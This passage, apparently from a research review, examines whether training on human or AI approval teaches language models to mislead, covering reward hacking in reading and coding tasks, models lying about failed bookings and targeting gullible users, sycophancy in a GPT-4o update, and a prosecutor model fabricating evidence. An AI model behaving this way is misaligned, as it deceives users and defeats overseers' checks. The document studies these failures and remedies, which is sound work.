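Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version invented evidence that fitted its answer. Before training, the model's fabricated quotations were sometimes nonsense or supported the other answer, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and any errors in their causal reasoning were harder to spot.

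The model could also mislead people with real quotations, so checking that a quotation was genuine wouldn't catch every error. One question asked about the Belphins, the rulers of Earth in a science-fiction story. They are robots, but both the untrained and trained versions of the model answered that they are an alien race and quoted the story in support. The evaluator who judged the untrained version saw that its quotation didn't support the answer, but the one who judged the trained version wrote that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct".

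The trained model's programs persuaded people by working on simple cases. One evaluator was completely confident in a program that passed all four of the evaluator's own tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Training had rewarded the model for writing programs that pass simple tests, so it isn't surprising that its programs also passed simple tests written by somebody else.

The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions, although the reward was not designed to encourage this. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the full tests and the trained model's program passed 32.6%. The evaluator rejected the better program because its clear structure made a missing condition easy to see. The trained model's program was too convoluted to follow, so the evaluator relied on three tests, all of which the program passed.

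As another shortcut, the evaluators looked for lines that would fail in unusual cases. In one problem, a cinema clerk has to give change to a queue of customers. The program written by the model before training accessed the entries for the previous two customers without checking that there were any, and an evaluator noticed. The program written after training was also wrong, but it avoided this common mistake and passed the evaluator's five tests. Avoiding the mistake, which would normally be an improvement, also removed a clue that the program had other faults.

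A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, did little better than guessing at telling good programs from bad ones in this experiment. It had separated good and bad programs almost perfectly when researchers deliberately trained a model to write flawed code.

### What the reading model could not see

The re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, appeared on the ICLR blog track in 2026. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had set out to build on the original code. When they reran the training with the general reward model, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even before reinforcement learning, it had chosen B 88.5% of the time.

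A likely reason is that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. The average story has about 5,000, so the model usually received only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not contain enough information to answer the question. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full stories.

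The reward models scored each argument from the question, the two choices and the argument, without the story, so they could not check quotations or reward answers for agreeing with the text. The policy mostly had to guess, and the reward model's scores could reflect little except how convincing the guess sounded. By the approval formula, if accuracy can't rise, any gain in approval has to come from people accepting a larger share of the answers.

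Accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, so the model may still have been able to learn something despite the missing text. Some questions probably contain hints in their wording. But a model that has seen a tenth of the story can probably gain much less by answering more accurately than by arguing better.

Chandna and colleagues then changed the training in three ways. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which can't process such long texts, with Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering and the reward model was instructed to judge correctness and distrust quotations that did not match the story. To find out how much the full story mattered, they ran another version with the new model and prompts but withheld the text that had been missing before.

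| Training run | Story | Model | Prompts | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the original | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Llama 2 | Original | About 50% |
| New model and prompts only | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Llama 3.1 | New | Close to chance |
| All three changes | Full for both | Llama 3.1 | New | About 70% |

With all three changes, the reward and accuracy rose together. The report gives the starting accuracy as 36% in one place and 49% in another, and the final accuracy as 70% and 72%. Guessing between two choices should give about 50%, so the lower starting figure may include answers that the model didn't finish. The improvement is large either way, and comparing the last two rows shows that most of it depended on access to the story.

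The comparison is less clear about what caused the misleading behaviour. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking in this experiment as rising reward with falling accuracy. By that definition, it had already disappeared in the middle row, where the story was still missing, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. No run tested the two separately. The middle-row result contradicts the re-examination's summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text.

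The definition is also narrower than the original claim. A model whose accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments become more persuasive fits unintended sophistry but doesn't count as reward hacking by this definition. The middle run might have produced such a model, but finding out would have required showing its answers to people.

The re-examination included no human study, so nobody has measured false acceptance after the corrected training. It could have risen even though accuracy improved. Suppose it rose from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original experiment. With accuracy at 50% before training and 70% afterwards, people would accept about 23 wrong answers in every hundred answers before training and 21 afterwards. They would be misled about as often, but each remaining mistake would be much harder to catch.

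### The reply, and what remains of the result

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information. They withheld the article so that the reward model would imitate people who don't have time to check a long article against every answer. They still regard the sophistry as unintended because they neither told the language model to deceive anyone nor rewarded it for doing so, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree. They also argued that standard training software commonly cuts long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones.

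The reply is a reasonable defence of using a weak judge, but having three minutes with a story is still different from having no story. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier work the reply cites had help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opponent who argued the other side. The reply is less convincing about the policy, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document would normally give it the document. The original paper also didn't mention that the stories had been cut, so readers could not have known how little room the model had to become more accurate.

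The human results still show that persuasiveness learned from a reward model that couldn't check answers carried over to people who could check a little. The evaluators had the whole story, and a model that had seen only its beginning became much better at misleading them. The same might happen in real training on questions where the model lacks the facts and the raters can't easily find them. On questions the model can learn to answer, the corrected run suggests that training will also make it more accurate.

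The re-examination covered only one of the three settings. The task-specific reward model had the same missing information, so its result has the same weakness, although nobody has rerun it. In programming, the experiment's code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. This is a smaller fault, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. The criticism therefore damages the programming result least, but that result also provides the least evidence about preference training as developers usually do it, because the reward was a deliberately weak automatic test rather than a model of human preferences.

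### A later test with an AI judge

No one appears to have repeated the human study with the corrected training. The nearest later test, which used an AI judge, is the baseline in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper mainly about a remedy. The researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the reward.

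The policy had the complete problem and plenty of room to improve. Its accuracy began slightly below the judge's, which was about 67%, and peaked at about 73% on problems it had not trained on. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less correlated with the truth, as the policy learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A policy trained on the known answers instead reached about 77%.

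This makes it harder to dismiss the original result as an effect of missing text. It also fits the corrected reading experiment, because accuracy can rise early in training and fall later. Chandna and colleagues trained for 536 steps, and a longer run might have ended differently. But the judge in the maths experiment was a small language model, and a solution that fools it won't necessarily fool a person. The judge also never changed, so the policy could keep exploiting the same weaknesses.

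### Feedback from users

Developers can also train on reactions from a chatbot's users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback is free and plentiful, and it shows what customers like. A user's own messages may also reveal opinions, moods and weaknesses, and the model can adapt its answers to them. Paid annotators usually rate somebody else's conversation, which contains no information about the annotator, so the model can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, since their messages reveal the same kind of information as a user's.

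In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds of training, harmful behaviour appeared in all four kinds of conversation they tested.

In the booking conversations, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is clear evidence that training can teach a model to get false claims accepted, though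 the claim of success worked because users could not see the error, not because the assistant argued well for it. The behaviour resembles the theoretical case of an agent that hides errors from its log.

In the advice conversations, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. That is persuasion too, because it changed their decisions. But users who took the harmful step had a good experience and rated the assistant well, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

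The other two kinds of conversation mostly show flattery. Users of a therapy chatbot said they badly wanted to do something destructive, and the model learned to encourage them. In political conversations, it strongly agreed with users' opinions, however extreme. These answers could do serious harm, but because they endorsed what users already wanted or believed, they are not evidence that the model could convince anyone of something new.

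The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful plans. The model learned to encourage those users and to give the others sensible advice. It told them apart by clues in their descriptions, such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and other clues worked as well. To see why training favours this, suppose encouragement gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one from anybody else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96 points, while encouraging only the susceptible 2% would raise it by 0.02, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

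Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training mix, did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, however, the trained model then stopped lying but steered users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

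All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose ones who would reward bad behaviour. They argue that a few real people would do the same and that a few are enough. They also cited the human study by Wen and colleagues to support their simulations. That support is weaker now, partly because of the re-examination, which Micah Carroll advised after co-leading the user-feedback study. He and his co-authors still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from annotators.

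Simulated customers also rewarded false claims about products. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained the shopping assistants that the bullshit experiment later examined, so the two studies are not independent. A purchase counted as −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed, and buying nothing counted as 0. As training on immediate satisfaction continued, ratings rose but the average value to customers fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. When customers learned how their purchase had turned out before rating the assistant, training made the assistant more honest and increased the average value to customers.

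Reports from working products involve real users, but they mainly show models learning superficial ways to win approval, which don't lead users to believe anything false. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers rewarded a chatbot for answers likely to receive a "Love" reaction. Messages that had earned this reaction often said goodbye affectionately. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly optimised version, which sometimes repeated the word many times. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar problem. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and rarely rewarded a useful clarifying question. The team therefore didn't train directly on predicted user reactions and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

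### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case with real users is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. The company had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says that as well as flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

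The update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so user feedback is a likely cause, but we don't know how much of the effect it produced.

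OpenAI also based its decision to release the model partly on users' approval. It gave good test and trial results more weight than its expert testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". Users' approval had thus influenced both the training and the trial that was supposed to catch the training's mistakes, and a trial based on approval can't reveal a fault that users like.

The case is strong evidence that a model can please users in a trial and still behave in ways its developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because OpenAI did not report how many of the model's claims were false, or whether users believed false claims more often than before. Many of the worst answers endorsed something the user had already said, so users' approval may show only that people like agreement. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release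 process. Those tests can detect a model that agrees too readily, but not one that has become better at defending its own mistakes.

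## Whether truth is easier to argue for than falsehood

A model that gets better at defending its answers may defend its correct answers better too. The harm from better persuasion depends on the truth advantage, which is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. In the approval formula, this is t − f, the approval that a model gains from each extra point of accuracy. If the advantage is large, training a model to persuade also trains it to be right, but if it is close to zero, the model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

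True claims usually have more evidence behind them, and someone who defends a false one may contradict themselves. But a persuader who invents evidence can offer whatever the listener would find most convincing. In recent experiments, the outcome has depended on what listeners already know, whether they can check the evidence, whether anyone tells them when earlier advice was wrong, and what instructions the persuader follows.

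### Listeners who already know the answer

The most direct test comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each. Half the questions were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One is which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in speeds up (forwards), and another is whether 0.999 recurring equals 1 (it does). They wanted questions that people often get wrong, and 90 students who tried them were right only 47% of the time.

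Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The advisor was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. The first three experiments involved 671 students at an American university. The fourth involved 263 people recruited online, nearly half of whom had a human advisor.

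People's trust in an advisor can depend on its record, so the fairest comparison uses conversations in which the record did not indicate whether the advisor was right this time. In 677 of these, a model disagreed with the participant. The model persuaded the participant 81% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

This advantage is only a weak incentive to be accurate. At these rates, a model that was right half the time would win 76% of such arguments, and one that was always right would win 81%. The first model could gain the same five percentage points without becoming more accurate, by making its wrong answers as convincing as its correct ones.

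The advantage also depended heavily on participants' initial confidence. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often the model succeeded.

| Participant's confidence | Model argues for the correct answer | Model argues for the wrong answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

People who were confident and right were much harder to persuade than people who were right but unsure. Confidence made less difference when people were wrong, so even those who were confidently wrong were fairly easy to correct. But participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Confidence may protect people even less in ordinary use, because they tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

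The advantage came from the conversation, not just from true answers sounding more plausible. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no argument. They were no more likely to accept the claim when it was true (25%) than when it was false (32%). Discussion may help because it exposes contradictions. It sometimes made the model give up, which happened in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer but in only one of the 1,467 where it defended a correct one. Nearly half of these cases came from a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, which asked when the jar was half full. The correct answer is day 9, but the model had to argue for day 5.

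Excluding the conversations in which the model gave up made the overall advantage slightly smaller and no longer quite statistically significant, but strengthened its link with confidence. Jones and colleagues treat the smaller figure as a lower limit, because a model may give up precisely when a participant has found the flaw in its argument.

They also point out that the correct answer was normally the one the model would have given anyway. The model may simply argue better for its own answers, in which case the advantage of arguing for the truth would disappear on questions the model gets wrong. Those questions matter most when a developer trains a model to defend its answers.

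In one experiment, human advisors persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 33% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. The gap was largest, 74% to 26%, when advisors had to argue against the answer they had originally chosen. When they argued for their own answer, it was 56% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to be particularly bad at defending something they believe is false. GPT-5's gap was 78% to 63%, which was not quite statistically significant. If the advantage of arguing for the truth partly reflects how badly people lie, it may shrink as persuaders improve, but the experiment was too small to establish that the advantage was smaller for GPT-5 than for people.

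*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that truth was not consistently easier to argue for than falsehood. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued for or against it. An automated fact-checker rated about nine in ten of these theories as false.

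In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Participants' belief in their theory began at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily, and belief fell by 12.9 points or rose by 11.9. The difference in size between the fall and the rise was not significant for either version. Since the participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, the result fits the finding that truth has little advantage with unsure listeners.

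Arguing for the truth was more likely to produce large changes of mind. In the first experiment, belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, but for only 7% of those who heard the case for it. Yet participants found the arguments of the model that promoted the theories stronger, and said they heard more from it that was new to them. This may be partly because it was supporting a suspicion they already half held. Training on those ratings would therefore have rewarded the misleading conversations.

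### Advisors with a bad record

Someone who can't tell whether an argument is sound may still notice that an advisor keeps being wrong. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it talked people out of the correct answer.

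| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The researchers estimated that people would have switched by chance only about 3% of the time. Participants who received feedback became much more wary of a model that had misled them. Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. It is also concerning that people who had seen the model be right four times usually let it talk them out of a correct answer (67%).

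Feedback protected people less when they were unsure. In the first experiment, participants had little confidence on the fifth question. A model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded them 61% of the time, even though they had learned of every mistake. A model that had always been right persuaded them 95% of the time. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%.

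In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted 81% of the model's correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones when it argued against their own. Resisting some wrong answers did not make them more sceptical later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. Even those who received feedback could not tell whether the model was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

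The participants had no financial reason to be right, each took part in only one session, and the questions were chosen to be tricky. People with more at stake might be more careful. But raters who never learn whether a model's answers were correct are in the same position as the participants who got no feedback, and so are many chatbot users.

### More claims, less accuracy

A persuader can also use false claims to support a conclusion that is neither true nor false, such as a political opinion. There may be no correct policy on immigration or housing, but the factual claims people make for a particular policy can be true or false.

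*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on this. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged about nine minutes. On a 100-point scale, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Participants who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36 to 42% of the initial effect a month later.

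The researchers used a language model with web access to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and compared some of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. The number of claims was the best predictor of how persuasive a model was. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than telling them to use stories or moral appeals did. But the same instruction reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and by 10 to 14 points for GPT-4.5.

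The researchers also tried two ways of training for persuasion and compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently after pretraining.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with a reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | No significant change | +4.9 points |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

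The method in the first row is the closest to training on human judgements. The reward model learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, and the system chose the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies at each turn. In the open Llama models that row covers, accuracy fell slightly. The drop in the last row is much larger, but OpenAI has not published enough about the two versions to show whether optimising for persuasion caused it.

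False claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims had no extra effect on persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The first result is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which may have been too little to affect persuasion.

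The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. They produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, and about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. A rater who is impressed by the amount of evidence would reward both increases. If the inaccurate claims don't add to the persuasive effect, a developer could remove them without making the model much less persuasive.

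### A juror who cannot check the evidence

Inventing evidence is much more effective when the listener can't check it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, whose records run from 1674 to 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor had three turns to address a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, which estimated the probability of guilt after each turn. The reward was the increase in that estimate, plus a small bonus for using the right format. It didn't depend on whether the defendant was guilty or the evidence was real.

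The researchers used a neutral juror, who began with a 50% estimate, and a stubborn juror, who began at 10% and was told to demand overwhelming proof. Before training, the prosecutors raised the stubborn juror's estimate by 37 to 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, they raised it by 86 points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training, the smaller model fabricated evidence in 73% of trials with the neutral juror and in nearly all trials with the stubborn juror.

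In one case, the juror's demands shaped the fabrications. Two men were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes, which a constable had found under a bed. After the first turn, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45%, noting that nobody had seen the theft or heard a confession. The prosecutor then produced a confession in one defendant's handwriting and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the video was impossible because the records end in 1913, before such video existed.

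A human juror would probably have found the video absurd. The model juror could not see the list of evidence, and it was told that the prosecution might leave things out but that anything the prosecution revealed "is always true". Invented evidence could therefore work as well as real evidence, with no risk of exposure. In the researchers' analysis, false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with large changes in the juror's estimate, as were some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument. The experiment is good evidence of what a model can learn when its judge cannot check its claims, but the rate of fabrication may be very different with human judges.

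Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own fabrications. They took fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training, and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. The models had the list of evidence, so they could have checked. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, which suggests they had become more blatant. But models from later in training were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately.

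The models could therefore recognise some of their fabrications but not others. This doesn't show which ones they recognised while writing them, and a model that says a false claim is true in the middle of a trial may still be playing the prosecutor. In a better test, the researchers also trained the models to detect fabrications. The models became almost perfect at it but used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before, so failure to notice fabrications is unlikely to be the main cause of those tactics.

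### Persuaders who have to tell the truth

Telling a model to argue truthfully can make it more persuasive for the truth than for falsehood, even when listeners would otherwise be persuaded about equally by either. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Its arguments against the conspiracy theories remained about as effective, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

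The instruction helped because it is hard to argue for a false answer without saying anything false. In the advice experiments, language models made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they defended a wrong answer and in 7% of those where they defended a correct one. They almost never relied on true but misleading statements alone. The remaining 4.6 points may still come partly from models choosing accurate facts that make a false theory look better than it is.

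Accurate dialogue can also reverse the effect of misleading dialogue. After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the model had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the advice experiments, by contrast, people without feedback went on trusting an advisor that had repeatedly misled them. It is unclear how much of the fall in belief came from the evidence and how much from being told that the model had been misleading. People would not normally get either unless somebody had checked the first conversation.

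Instructions to tell the truth can lose their effect during training. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor models a list of 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones, including giving false information. This reduced the use of forbidden tactics by 6 to 14% before reinforcement learning, but the benefit faded as the models trained on the juror's verdicts. Some models restated the rules in their reasoning and then broke them. Fine-tuning on honest examples before reinforcement learning had a larger effect, but that also faded.

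Changing the reward worked better. When the researchers subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden tactic, equivalent to a 30-point change in the juror's estimate, the models used 55 to 57% fewer of them. However, their persuasion improved much less, by about 26 to 27% over the course of training. Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini improved both results, with 61 to 72% fewer forbidden tactics and a 31 to 49% gain in persuasion.

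The penalty worked better against pressure, such as telling the juror what to believe, than against falsehood and distortion. Pressure is visible in the wording, whereas detecting an invented fact requires comparing the argument with the evidence. The model that imposed the penalty had a list of the evidence, which the juror lacked, but in everyday use there is often no such list. The same model measured the results, so some of the improvement could reflect tactics it missed. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts in a sample of 30 trials, but those trials came from the early and intermediate stages of training, not from the end, when the models had trained under the penalty for longest.

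## Training signals that tie reward to correctness

Besides penalising false claims, developers can tie reward to correctness by checking results with a program, having a second model look for mistakes, or favouring solutions that a weaker checker can follow. In the approval formula, these methods all aim to lower the false acceptance rate, f, without lowering the acceptance rate for correct answers, t. If a checker accepted every correct answer and no wrong ones, approval would equal accuracy, and a policy could earn more reward only by being right more often.

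### Machine-checked proofs

Reward can be tied to correctness most closely in mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, the author states a theorem formally and then gives the steps of its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. Comments, confident wording and the author's reputation don't affect the result, and a single invalid step makes the kernel reject the proof. A developer can therefore give a model a reward of 1 when Lean accepts its proof and 0 otherwise.

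*OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of a Yang-Mills proof written by the company's AI. OpenAI had not yet released the written version, which is 1,147 pages long. Few people could check an argument that long by reading it, and fluent prose might hide a gap for years, but Lean's check didn't depend on the prose.

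People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Fermat's last theorem shows how this can go wrong. An Anthropic model produced a machine-checkable proof of it in 30 hours that same month, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so if someone forgot to write "positive", the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept that one-line disproof, even though it has no bearing on Fermat's theorem. If someone instead required n to be both greater and less than 2, the statement would be true only because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

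A mathematician can check the statement of Fermat's theorem in a minute, but the Yang-Mills problem is much harder to state. It asks for a rigorous quantum version of the equations that physicists use for the strong nuclear force, and for a proof that the lightest particle in this theory has a mass above zero. The formal statement has to define what counts as such a theory, and something trivial might satisfy a definition that is too weak. Expert judgement therefore still matters, though checking definitions is much less work than checking the whole argument. Since OpenAI chose the physicists, outsiders may want their own experts to check the definitions too.

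During training, a model that translates an ordinary question into Lean and then proves its own translation can earn the reward by turning a hard question into an easy one. The developer can prevent this by supplying the Lean statements in advance, but then people have to write or check each one.

### Tests and known answers

Programs are harder to check than proofs, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a policy has to write a program that recognises leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. The tests use the years 2023, 2024 and 2000. All three rules in the table pass, so each earns the full reward.

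| Rule in the program | Tests passed | Correct for the years 1900 to 2299 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4, but years ending in 00 must be divisible by 400 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Divisible by 4 | 3 of 3 | 99% |
| Equal to 2000 or 2024 | 3 of 3 | 76% |

Hidden tests on randomly chosen years would help more against the program that memorised the answers than against the one that only checks divisibility by 4. Ten such tests would expose the first program 93% of the time. The second is wrong for only three of the 400 years (1900, 2100 and 2200), so even 100 random tests would expose it only 53% of the time. A single test on 1900 would expose it, if the person writing the tests thought of it. Developers can also add better tests to old problems. CodeContests+, for instance, adds tests written by language models to an existing set of programming problems, and accepts fewer wrong programs than the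 original. A developer can also combine the check with imitation of good examples, which greatly reduced cheating in the experiment by Damani and colleagues.

Checking against a known answer creates a different problem. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Training then favours guessing, however little the model knows. If a wrong answer earned −1 and "I don't know" still earned 0, guessing would earn more on average only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

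A reward for correct answers also does not supply facts that the model never learned. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, trained a Qwen reasoning model to answer factual questions, using the openings of another model's direct answers to steer it away from long reasoning. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 18.9% to 28.3%, a large relative gain, but more than 70% of its responses still failed to give the correct answer.

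### Debate

Most questions have no automatic check. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for these in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards the model that won. The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). If this is true, a well-informed opponent can expose a debater's false claims, and the judge can pick the winner by which side's claims withstood rebuttal, without having to know the answer.

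Michael and colleagues tested this with 19 people, including 12 from New York University's debating team. They argued about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read, but they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

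*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with language models as the experts. The table shows how often judges chose the correct one of two answers.

| Experiment | Judges | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
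| Khan and colleagues, model experts | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model experts | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The remaining mistakes suggest that more skilful experts would lead to fewer errors in debate but more in consultancy. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the debater defending the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the expert, they found no difference between debate and consultancy, perhaps because it was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

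Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasive skill by generating several arguments and selecting the ones that a model without access to the story found most persuasive. As the experts became more persuasive, the model judge became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. The debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. Optimising for persuasion can therefore help or harm accuracy, depending on whether anyone argues the other side.

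This result relied on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater could invent a version of the story that supported the wrong answer, and a judge who couldn't read the story couldn't tell which version was real. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the text, so debate may help much less when a judge has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

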